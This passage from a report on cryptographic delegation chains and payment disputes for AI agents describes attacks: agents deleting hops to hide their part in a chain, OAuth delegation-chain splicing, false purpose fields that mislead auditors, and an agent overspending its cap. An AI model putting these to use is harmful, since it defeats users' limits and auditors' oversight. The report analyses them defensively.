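- *s*₃ = Sign(*sk*₂, (*L*₃, *pk*₃))

The user's side creates a temporary key pair, signs the public key, *pk*₁, together with the limits, and gives the travel agent the private key, *sk*₁. The travel agent creates another pair, signs hop 2 with *sk*₁, and passes on *sk*₂ but not *sk*₁. The hotel checks *s*₁ with the root public key, reads *pk*₁ from that hop, uses it to check *s*₂, and continues this way to the last hop. The reservation agent can't delete hop 3, because it would then have to prove that it holds *sk*₂.

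The temporary keys show that the chain is intact but don't identify the agents. Linked credentials identify them because each hop names the next agent's own long-lasting public key. No agent passes on its private key, and the last agent signs the booking. AP2's open and closed mandates form a short chain of this kind.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain as complete if it starts with a human user, the recipient of each token is the sender of the next, and every token after the first contains the hash of the one before. When a hotel checks all the signatures in such a chain, they prove which keys passed on which permissions and in what order, but not that the keys belong to different companies, since one operator could create them all.

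### Checking, reading and cancelling a hop

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Linked credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | whoever has the issuer's secret | anyone with the root public key | anyone with the root public key |
| What the hotel can read | all the limits | all the limits | all the limits and every agent's public key |
| Can a thief use a copy? | yes | yes | only with the last agent's private key |
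| How to cancel one hop | the issuer refuses its tag | verifiers refuse its signature | verifiers refuse its signature or the agent's key |

Veski and colleagues chose macaroons over Biscuits partly because public-key signatures are slower and the tokens are larger. Prakash's measurements suggest that this matters little for most agents, because checking a Biscuit with five delegations took less than a millisecond, while a language model takes seconds to respond. Being able to check the chain without calling the issuer matters more to the hotel than speed or token size.

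A hotel that reads the whole chain of authorization records learns that the user allowed $480 for the room and $1,500 for the trip. Salted hashes can hide some fields, but the hotel can't check a request against a hidden limit. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting services choose between showing every agent in a chain, some of them, or only the current one. Showing fewer agents also reduces how much of the chain a service can check for itself.

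Suppose the travel agent wants to revoke the hotel-booking agent's authority. With macaroons, the issuer recomputes every tag anyway, so it can refuse any macaroon that passes through *t*₂. This stops the hotel-booking agent and every agent it delegated to, without affecting the flights. If the travel agent gave two agents identical limits, their tags would be identical, so each hop should include a random number. With signed chains, every hotel needs an up-to-date list of cancelled hops. Prakash mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

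Withdrawing authority is harder when chains of delegation merge. If two agents delegate to the same hotel-booking agent, either should be able to withdraw its authorization without disrupting the booking agent's work for the other. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that cancels individual links and lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path to that agent remains valid.

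### What the proposals for agents record

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes the first delegation, from a user to an agent. Dalugoda's *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance, 2026) and Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) cover longer chains of delegation.

| Proposal | Main contents of a hop | Who signs it | Does each hop narrow the limits? |
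|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | references to the user's and agent's identity tokens, scope, expiry | user | covers one hop |
| HDP 0.1 | position in the chain, agent, time, summary of the action | issuer | no |
| AIP | sender, recipient, permitted tools, budget, purpose | the delegating agent | yes |

The design by South and colleagues would give the hotel the most information about the user. An identity provider, such as a service behind "sign in with" buttons, signs a token about the user, and a second token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both, for instance by their hashes. The hotel can check all three with the identity provider. But a delegation token that names the travel agent provides no evidence about the reservation agent.

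HDP traces the task further, but its record of each hop contains no narrower limits. The reservation agent's token would still state the scope of the whole trip, and Dalugoda leaves other software to compare actions with that scope.

Version 0.1 also signs every hop with the issuer's key. To add a hop, an agent must therefore contact the issuer or have a copy of the issuer's private key. If the hotel-booking agent had that key, it could also forge the user's original authorization. Dalugoda acknowledges that these signatures don't show which agent produced a hop, and plans separate agent keys for version 0.2.

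HDP's checks also don't detect hops deleted from the end of a chain. Each hop's signature covers the hops before it, so deleting a hop from the middle breaks the later signatures, but no later signature covers the last hop. The reservation agent could delete its own entry and the hotel-booking agent's, leaving a chain that ends at the travel agent and would pass all seven checks. An agent could evade the limit on the number of hops in the same way. Agent keys would solve this if the hotel also required a fresh signature from the last agent named in the chain.

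Dalugoda estimates that a token with ten hops is 4 to 8 kilobytes long and takes less than 2 milliseconds to check, but describes no experiment. The time is plausible, since checking eleven signatures at under 100 microseconds each would take at most about one millisecond.

AIP uses Biscuit tokens for longer chains. In Prakash's example, the first hop permits every tool with a budget of $5.00, the second permits searching and browsing with a budget of $0.50, and the third permits only searching with a budget of $0.10. The last agent can add a signed report of the result and the cost, here $0.03. That report is the agent's own account unless another party also checks and signs it.

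A budget in AIP is a ceiling for a single token, and when an agent calls a tool, the verifier checks only that the stated budget isn't negative. A hotel that made only this check would not compare the price of the room with the $480 limit. Prakash leaves control of actual spending to the software that runs the agents.

Prakash measured AIP's overhead on an Apple M3 Max computer. Each hop added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In ten runs with two agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds of the 2.75-second run time.

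Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP blocked all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the six kinds but allowed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation with an empty purpose field, both of which AIP explicitly forbids. The test confirms that AIP's code follows those rules, but repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little evidence. An agent that wanted to mislead an auditor could still enter a false reason in the purpose field.

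Few agents are close to doing any of this in practice. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that of 30 deployed agent systems, only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests.

### Combining parts of different chains

An attacker who can't forge a delegation chain may be able to assemble one from valid parts. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) describes a general version of this threat, called instance spoofing, in which someone applies a valid user's delegation token to a different delegation.

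*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, describes how this could happen with OAuth. Alice has authorised agent X, and Bob has separately authorised agent N. The attack then takes three steps:

1. Agent X, which is malicious, obtains a credential for agent N, either by stealing it or with N's help.
2. X sends the server Alice's token and N's credential.
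3. The server finds that each is valid and issues a signed token stating that N is acting for Alice, by way of X.

N took part only in Bob's chain and never dealt with Alice. The OAuth standard doesn't require the server to check that the two inputs belong together. Under the standard, however, services are to treat earlier agents in the chain as information only and not base access decisions on them. The danger is therefore greatest where a company uses the record of earlier agents for audits or to decide how far to trust a request.

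The write-up is the work of one person, Chiradeep (2026), who used AI tools to help produce it, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. When Chiradeep discussed it on the IETF OAuth group's mailing list, Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, replied that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for each server, but agreed that the standard needs more security guidance. Chiradeep conceded that a Microsoft vulnerability cited as a precedent was less closely related than the write-up had suggested. The attack seems sound, because it needs only a server that checks the two inputs separately.

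One remedy is for Alice's token to name the next agent, so that the server refuses N's credential. But X could first ask the server for a new token that names N, so the server must also check whether X may pass on Alice's authority. Alice can't list every permitted agent at the start, because agents often find each other while they work. The server can instead check each hop as it happens, but this adds a network call every time, and a server outage would stop all delegation.

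In a hash-linked chain, X can't move a hop from Bob's chain into Alice's, because the hop contains the hash of a different parent. X can still sign a new hop from itself to N, within the limits of its own authority. To prevent that, Alice's first hop has to restrict who may receive her authority or forbid further delegation.

### How a task drifts

Suppose the user had asked for "somewhere quiet near the conference centre, and keep it flexible because my dates may change":

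1. The travel agent asks the hotel-booking agent for a flexible booking near the conference centre.
2. The hotel-booking agent takes "flexible" to mean that the guest isn't fussy, and asks for the cheapest room nearby.
3. The reservation agent books a non-refundable room above a nightclub for $390.

The price, dates and hotel are within the limits at every hop, and all the signatures are valid. Even when every message is intact, the final action can depart from the original intent because agents reinterpret ambiguous instructions one after another. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this multi-hop semantic drift in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft from Huawei.

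Narrowing the permissions does not prevent this. Attenuation guarantees that *P*₃ is inside *P*₁, but *P*₃ may contain nothing from *W*, what the user would be happy with. If the user wants a refundable booking, an agent that narrows "hotels in Lisbon" to three hotels with no refunds has followed the rule but removed every booking the user wanted. Narrowing does limit the damage, since the agents can't use this permission to book a $2,000 suite or a hotel in Madrid.

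It also preserves any wish the user's first mandate states as a testable limit. If hop 1 had required a refundable rate, and the hotel had published its refund terms in machine-readable form, the booking would have failed whatever the later agents wrote, though the meaning of "quiet" could still have shifted from one agent to the next.

Jiang and colleagues recommend attenuation and signed links to guard against agents that tamper with instructions and limits that get lost along the way, but they don't list semantic drift among the threats these measures address. They warn that the original meaning may be impossible to recover once agents have reduced it to specific instructions. They propose sending the limits of the original intent along with the task. Any agent that rewrites the task would have to check its version against those limits, and the service that carries out the action would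 have to check again.

Such checks don't cover vague words such as "flexible". HDP partly helps, because its root signature covers a plain-language statement of the user's intent. If that statement contained the user's own words, the hotel-booking agent could read that the dates might change instead of relying on the travel agent's paraphrase. But everyone in the chain would also see the request, and a dishonest agent could ignore the statement.

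Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent may also keep working after the agent that gave it the task has changed its plan. If the travel agent moves the trip to Porto, the reservation agent can still book Hotel Tejo until 15 January, using a chain that was accurate when the agents signed it.

The user who approved hop 1 agreed to flights and hotels in Lisbon for up to $1,500, but probably did not foresee that a program three hops away would book a non-refundable room. For bookings that are expensive or hard to cancel, the hotel can ask for the user's signature on the final reservation.

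## What the record is worth in a dispute

Suppose the sneaker user finds the 199-dollar charge on a card statement three weeks later and tells the bank they never agreed to it. The merchant responds with the signed checkout mandate. Whether this record is non-repudiable, as payment firms hope, depends on what the user denies.

### Three different denials

The user might deny that their key signed the mandate. Surapani and colleagues call proof that defeats this denial "key-holder non-repudiation" and consider it reliably achievable.

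A user might admit signing but deny that they intended the purchase. Surapani and colleagues call proof against this denial "intent non-repudiation" and describe it as an open problem. A language model makes choices between the task the user approved and the final action, and those choices leave no cryptographic trace. The researchers don't think more cryptography can close this gap. They see two alternatives, which are to bring the user back for consequential actions or to prove by formal methods that the final action must fall within the original instruction. Formal proof might work for "one pair of this product for at most 200 dollars", but it is hard to see how it would work for "a really nice gift".

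Finally, the user might admit both of these things and still deny owing the money. That is a legal question that a valid signature doesn't settle. For example, a 15-year-old who had a valid key and clearly meant to buy the sneakers can often still cancel the contract.

AP2's documentation promises "a non-repudiable, cryptographic audit trail for every transaction", but doesn't specify how to use the trail to resolve a dispute, how long to keep it or how to retrieve it. The promise is defensible only if "non-repudiable" refers to keys. Elsewhere, AP2 has the more modest aim of supplying evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules.

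### Reassembling the evidence

The record may be spread across several firms. According to AP2, the merchant or the shopping agent may be able to supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The payment mandate and its receipt may come from the shopping agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor. A reviewer then repeats the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate and follows the hashes that link the signed checkout to the payment mandate and the two receipts. The sneaker mandate will have expired by then, so the reviewer has to compare its expiry time with the time of the purchase.

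AP2 doesn't list the user among the parties who can supply the evidence, which is a serious gap. The shopping agent holds the user's copy, and the user may blame the company that runs that agent. A trusted surface could solve this by giving the user a copy of every mandate it signs.

### The burden of proof in the EU

The EU's current payment rules are in *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2. Ashurst explains that under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies having consented, Article 72, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*, requires the payment provider, usually a bank, to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical fault in its service affected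 the payment.

Under the article's second paragraph, which Lawplayer reproduces, the recorded use of a payment instrument will "not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the payer authorised the payment, or that the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must supply supporting evidence. The rule should also apply to a signed mandate if the mandate is part of the bank's record of how the customer paid. A court could still find the mandate convincing, but the bank can't assume that the mandate alone is sufficient proof.

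EU law also generally requires strong customer authentication, a check with two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that this becomes impossible when an agent pays without the customer's involvement, and that banks will find it harder to show that the customer authorised the payment. "Impossible" seems too strong, because the sneaker user could pass the check when approving the open mandate. It is less clear whether a check made before anyone knew the final price is enough. If the bank didn't require strong authentication at all, the customer bears no loss under PSD2 unless they acted fraudulently.

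The EU is preparing to replace PSD2 with a new directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted the texts when Legal 500 published *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) on 19 November. Both will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to PwC Legal, so PSD2 will govern agents' purchases until at least the second half of 2028.

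The PSR would give consumers a new right to a refund when a criminal manipulates them by posing as their payment provider. The consumer must report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police, and the provider can refuse only if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. This right would probably not help the victim of a prompt injection, because the attacker deceives the agent rather than the consumer and usually has no need to pose as the payment provider.

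### American payment law

In the United States, Regulation Z covers credit cards and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a consumer who gives adequate notice of unauthorised payments can usually lose no more than 50 dollars on a credit card and up to 500 dollars on a debit card. The consumer's bank generally pays first. Under the card networks' rules, it can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with sufficient evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment and that it was authenticated, and a mandate could serve as that evidence.

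Federal law also puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank for credit card charges, but the definition of "unauthorised" is hard to apply to agents. Under Regulation Z, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. An agent has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct led others to believe it had permission.

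Regulation E can be harsher on consumers. Under its official commentary, a consumer who gives someone else, such as a family member or co-worker, a card and permission to use it is liable even if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. An AI agent isn't a legal person, but the company that runs it is, so a bank could try to argue that a user whose agent overspent is liable under this rule.

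### What a signature adds in law

Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and signatures, a court can't reject a signature merely because it is electronic. But only a "qualified" signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified signature requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised company.

For companies, such as the agent provider that signed the sneaker mandates, eIDAS provides for a "seal". A seal is evidence that a document came from that company and that nobody has changed it, but it isn't the user's signature.

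Racioppi designed Mandato, the proxy for agents' tool calls, with these rules in mind. In the planned final version, the person granting authority signs with a qualified certificate, and qualified timestamps give the log a legal presumption of integrity. Racioppi modelled the mandate on the civil-law contract of the same name, under which one person acts on another's behalf, but concedes that this legal reading is "not settled doctrine". Courts regularly accept business records and decide how much weight to give them, so Racioppi goes too far in calling ordinary application logs "nearly worthless in a dispute". A qualified signature would not end every argument either, just as people who sign by hand can still claim forgery or deception.

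Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. So the user in the sneaker example can't get out of the purchase just because a program placed the order. But the merchant still has to show that the order was the user's act, and a security procedure such as a signature is one way to do so.

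The act also lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website that offers no chance to correct it. The individual must give prompt notice, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule doesn't clearly apply when the user's own agent makes the mistake.

### What American Express has promised

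American Express announced protection against agents' errors on 14 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that few people were using agents to shop at the time. An executive told This Week in Fintech that the company would cover an agent's error if the agent was registered and had shared the cardholder's intent.

The terms that American Express published are narrower:

- The card must be a US credit card that American Express issued.
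- The agent must be registered and must use the company's developer kit.
- American Express must have received the purchase intent, which the cardholder must have authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

A successful claim covers the whole transaction and other reasonable charges that the error caused. The protection adds to the ordinary dispute process, so a user who doesn't qualify keeps their other rights. But the company says only that it will offer the protection "in the future", and reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

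The card networks already promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, subject to conditions. Mondaq also describes tools from Visa and Mastercard that help merchants distinguish approved agents from hostile bots. These tools should reduce fraud, but recognising an agent doesn't commit anyone to paying for its mistakes.

### A thief used the key

Suppose the user's wallet signed the sneaker mandates on an evening when a thief had the phone and its passcode. The record shows that the user's key approved one pair of sneakers for up to 200 dollars and that the agent stayed within those limits, but it doesn't show who was holding the phone.

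The merchant's record of the delivery address would be the most useful further evidence. Delivery to the user's home would suggest that the user authorized the purchase, though a thief could have collected the sneakers from the doorstep. A parcel locker in another city would suggest that the thief authorized it. The time the user reported the theft and a trusted timestamp on the mandate would also help.

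The user would probably recover most or all of the money. In the EU, the bank must refund the payment unless it can prove fraud or gross negligence, though PSD2 lets it withhold up to 50 euros in some cases. Writing the passcode on the back of the phone might count as gross negligence. On an American credit card, the user would lose at most 50 dollars.

The bank and the merchant must then settle who bears the loss. When a merchant uses 3-D Secure, the confirmation step that card issuers run for online purchases, the card networks' rules usually leave fraud losses with the issuer. The merchant would want the same treatment for a verified mandate, but AP2 leaves that decision to the networks. Without that protection, the merchant may lose both the sneakers and the money even though it made every required check.

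### The screen showed something else

Now suppose the right person approved the mandate, but the screen showed the wrong terms. It showed the gold sneakers and a cap of 200 dollars, while the mandate contained the code for the collector's bundle and a cap of 400 dollars. The agent buys the bundle for 390 dollars. Every signature and hash is valid and the purchase is within the mandate's limits, so the record fully supports the merchant.

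To contradict the record, the user needs evidence of what the screen displayed, such as the display text, the version of the app's code that was running at the time, or a screenshot. Most of this evidence is controlled by the company that made the screen. Complaints from other customers about the same app on the same day might be more persuasive than anything the user has.

In the EU, the user can argue that they never consented to a payment of 390 dollars. If the bank's wallet displayed the false figures, the bank would probably have to refund the money, because it must prove that no fault in its service affected the payment. If a separate company's shopping app displayed them, the bank can say that its service worked properly. PSD2 also lets a bank and its customer agree on the form of consent, so the bank's terms might treat a signed mandate as consent. A user with no evidence about the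 screen could well lose against the bank and have to pursue the app's maker.

American Express's protection might not help either, because it covers purchases that deviate from the intent the company received. If the company received the false mandate, the bundle matches that intent exactly.

### The agent bought the wrong shoe within the limits

The user asked for gold sneakers, but the agent's model added white as an acceptable color. The screen accurately showed both colors, and the user skimmed it and approved. The agent bought the white pair for $189.

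The merchant's case is strongest when the user asked for gold but the agent bought the white pair. The record shows that the user's limits allowed the white pair, that the agent chose it and that the merchant sold what it had agreed to sell. The user's evidence is the chat containing their request, which is in the agent provider's log. The chat proves that the model misread the request, but the merchant never saw it and had no reason to doubt the mandate.

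The user would probably bear the loss, or at least the trouble of returning the shoes. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. In the United States, the user mostly depends on the shop's return policy. American Express would probably treat the white pair as matching the authenticated intent and refuse the claim.

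A claim against the agent provider is possible because its model made the mistake. The provider has probably tried to exclude such claims in its terms of service, and it can reply that the user approved an accurate screen. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, the question is whether the agent stayed within the authority it received. Here it did, at least formally. According to Mondaq, courts have not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems.

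### The agent broke the limit and nobody checked

In the last case, the mandate correctly caps the price at 200 dollars, but the agent pays 299 for the gold sneakers. The credential provider releases the payment token without checking the price against the cap.

Here the record supports the user. The open payment mandate sets a cap of 200, and the closed one is for 299. Both amounts are signed and explicit, whereas a chat log could be ambiguous. The only remaining question is whether the user later approved a higher cap.

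A reviewer who followed AP2's dispute steps literally could still miss the breach and approve the 299-dollar payment. The steps repeat the checks of the merchant and the payment processor, but not those of the credential provider and the network, the only ones that test the cap. AP2 should add a cap check to these steps.

It is less clear who pays for the breach. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, suggests asking first whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, and then whether each transaction stayed within them. When a transaction exceeds the limits, as the 299-dollar payment did, the firm thinks the company that deployed the AI may have to take some responsibility. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the same problem as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome.

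Freshfields (2026) finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a spending limit, and looks to authorised push payment fraud for an analogy. In that fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, and British rules make the sending and receiving payment firms share the cost of reimbursing most victims. The analogy is imperfect because Demo Merchant is not a criminal and delivered real shoes.

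The credential provider should bear the loss because, unlike the merchant, it had the cap, a duty to check it and the power to stop the payment. But an ordinary chargeback could take the money from the merchant, and an American debit-card user could face the argument that people are liable for agents who exceed their authority. American Express's protection, by contrast, seems designed for this case.

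The user also can't expect to keep the sneakers and get back all 299 dollars. Under ordinary agency law, a court may treat someone who knowingly keeps an unauthorised purchase as having approved it. American Express's requirement to start a return first is reasonable for the same reason.

### Should a valid signature settle the matter?

Merchants have good reason to want reliable proof, because some customers forget a purchase, regret it or lie about it, and under the chargeback system the merchant pays if it can't disprove the customer's claim. A Mondaq article predicts that merchants without an accepted form of proof will block agents with the tools they already use against bots, which would also hurt honest users. Laurence Booth, who runs the British payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that existing UK dispute rules are largely written for human buyers, and that a shared way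 to record what the customer asked for would make it clearer who is responsible.

Banks face a similar problem. If every customer could undo a signed purchase by denying it, the signature would be worth little, and the cost of false claims would raise prices for everyone.

Consumers can answer that a signature is least informative in exactly the cases that reach a dispute. Suppose people and agents make a million purchases with valid signatures. Thieves with stolen keys make 100 of them, and all 100 victims complain. Another 300 customers dispute purchases that they did in fact authorise. Then:

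- share of thefts among all signed purchases = 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%
- share of thefts among disputed purchases = 100 / (100 + 300) = 25%

A bank that reasoned from the first figure would confidently reject all 400 claims and be wrong about a quarter of them. The signature was valid in every dispute, so it can't help the bank separate the thefts from the rest. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever victims are much more likely to complain than satisfied customers.

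Bank cards provide a precedent. After British banks introduced chip cards with PINs, they refused some customers' fraud claims because bank records showed that someone had entered the correct PIN. In 2010, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing the PIN. A device placed between the card and the shop's terminal sent the terminal a signal that the PIN was correct, while the card processed the payment as if the shop were checking a handwritten signature. The receipt recorded a PIN check that had never happened, even though the card's cryptography worked.

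The weakness was in a claim that was sent with the cryptographic data but not protected by it. Mandates contain similar claims. When an agent provider signs a statement that the user approved a purchase with a fingerprint, the signature protects the statement from later changes but doesn't prove that the fingerprint check took place. The customer can't inspect the provider's servers to find out.

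If a valid signature automatically left the loss with the customer, banks and agent providers would have less reason to spend money on preventing fraud. They can improve their screens, replace weak keys and watch for unusual orders, while a customer can do little beyond guarding a phone.

PSD2's rule seems about right for these reasons. A bank can use a signed mandate as evidence, which may be strong when the goods went to the customer's home and the customer has bought from the shop before. But the bank still has to look at the rest of the case. A customer who points to a broken limit should have the claim handled faster, because the signed record itself contains the proof.

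### The privacy cost of keeping proof

A record is useful in a dispute only if somebody still has it. EU customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a merchant that deletes its mandates after 90 days could have no defence against a later claim. AP2 sets no retention period.

Thirteen months of mandates reveal a lot about a person. Daily lunch orders show where someone was at noon, and the spending limits show how much they were willing to pay. With an ordinary card payment, the issuer sees the shop and the total. But American Express told This Week in Fintech that it logs and stores the intent that agents share, which could include a flight the cardholder wanted but never bought.

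Fuller records would settle more disputes, including the one over the white sneakers, where the chat was the only evidence supporting the user. But Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can contain the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data it retrieved, making the log a valuable target for attackers. They suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting the purposes for which the log may be read, and managing how long it is kept.

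Racioppi's log stores only hashes of sensitive values. This keeps personal data out of the log, but somebody must still keep the original values to reveal them in a dispute. If only the user has them, a dishonest user can delete any that would help the merchant. If only the agent provider has them, it can delete any that would expose its mistake. Giving each a copy prevents either from destroying the evidence alone, but the data can then leak from two places.

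The draft PSR shows what firmer rules might look like, though the relevant provisions cover payments from bank accounts through outside services, not card purchases. The final compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires banks to give customers a dashboard of their continuing consents, where they can withdraw access at any time. The dashboard keeps withdrawn and expired consents on record for two years. An outside service that has to use the bank's ordinary customer interface must log the data it accesses and normally delete those logs after three years.

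The dashboard must show who has access, to which account, for what purpose and until when. It does not have to show a spending cap, so a customer who wanted to prove that an agent had exceeded one would still need the mandate.
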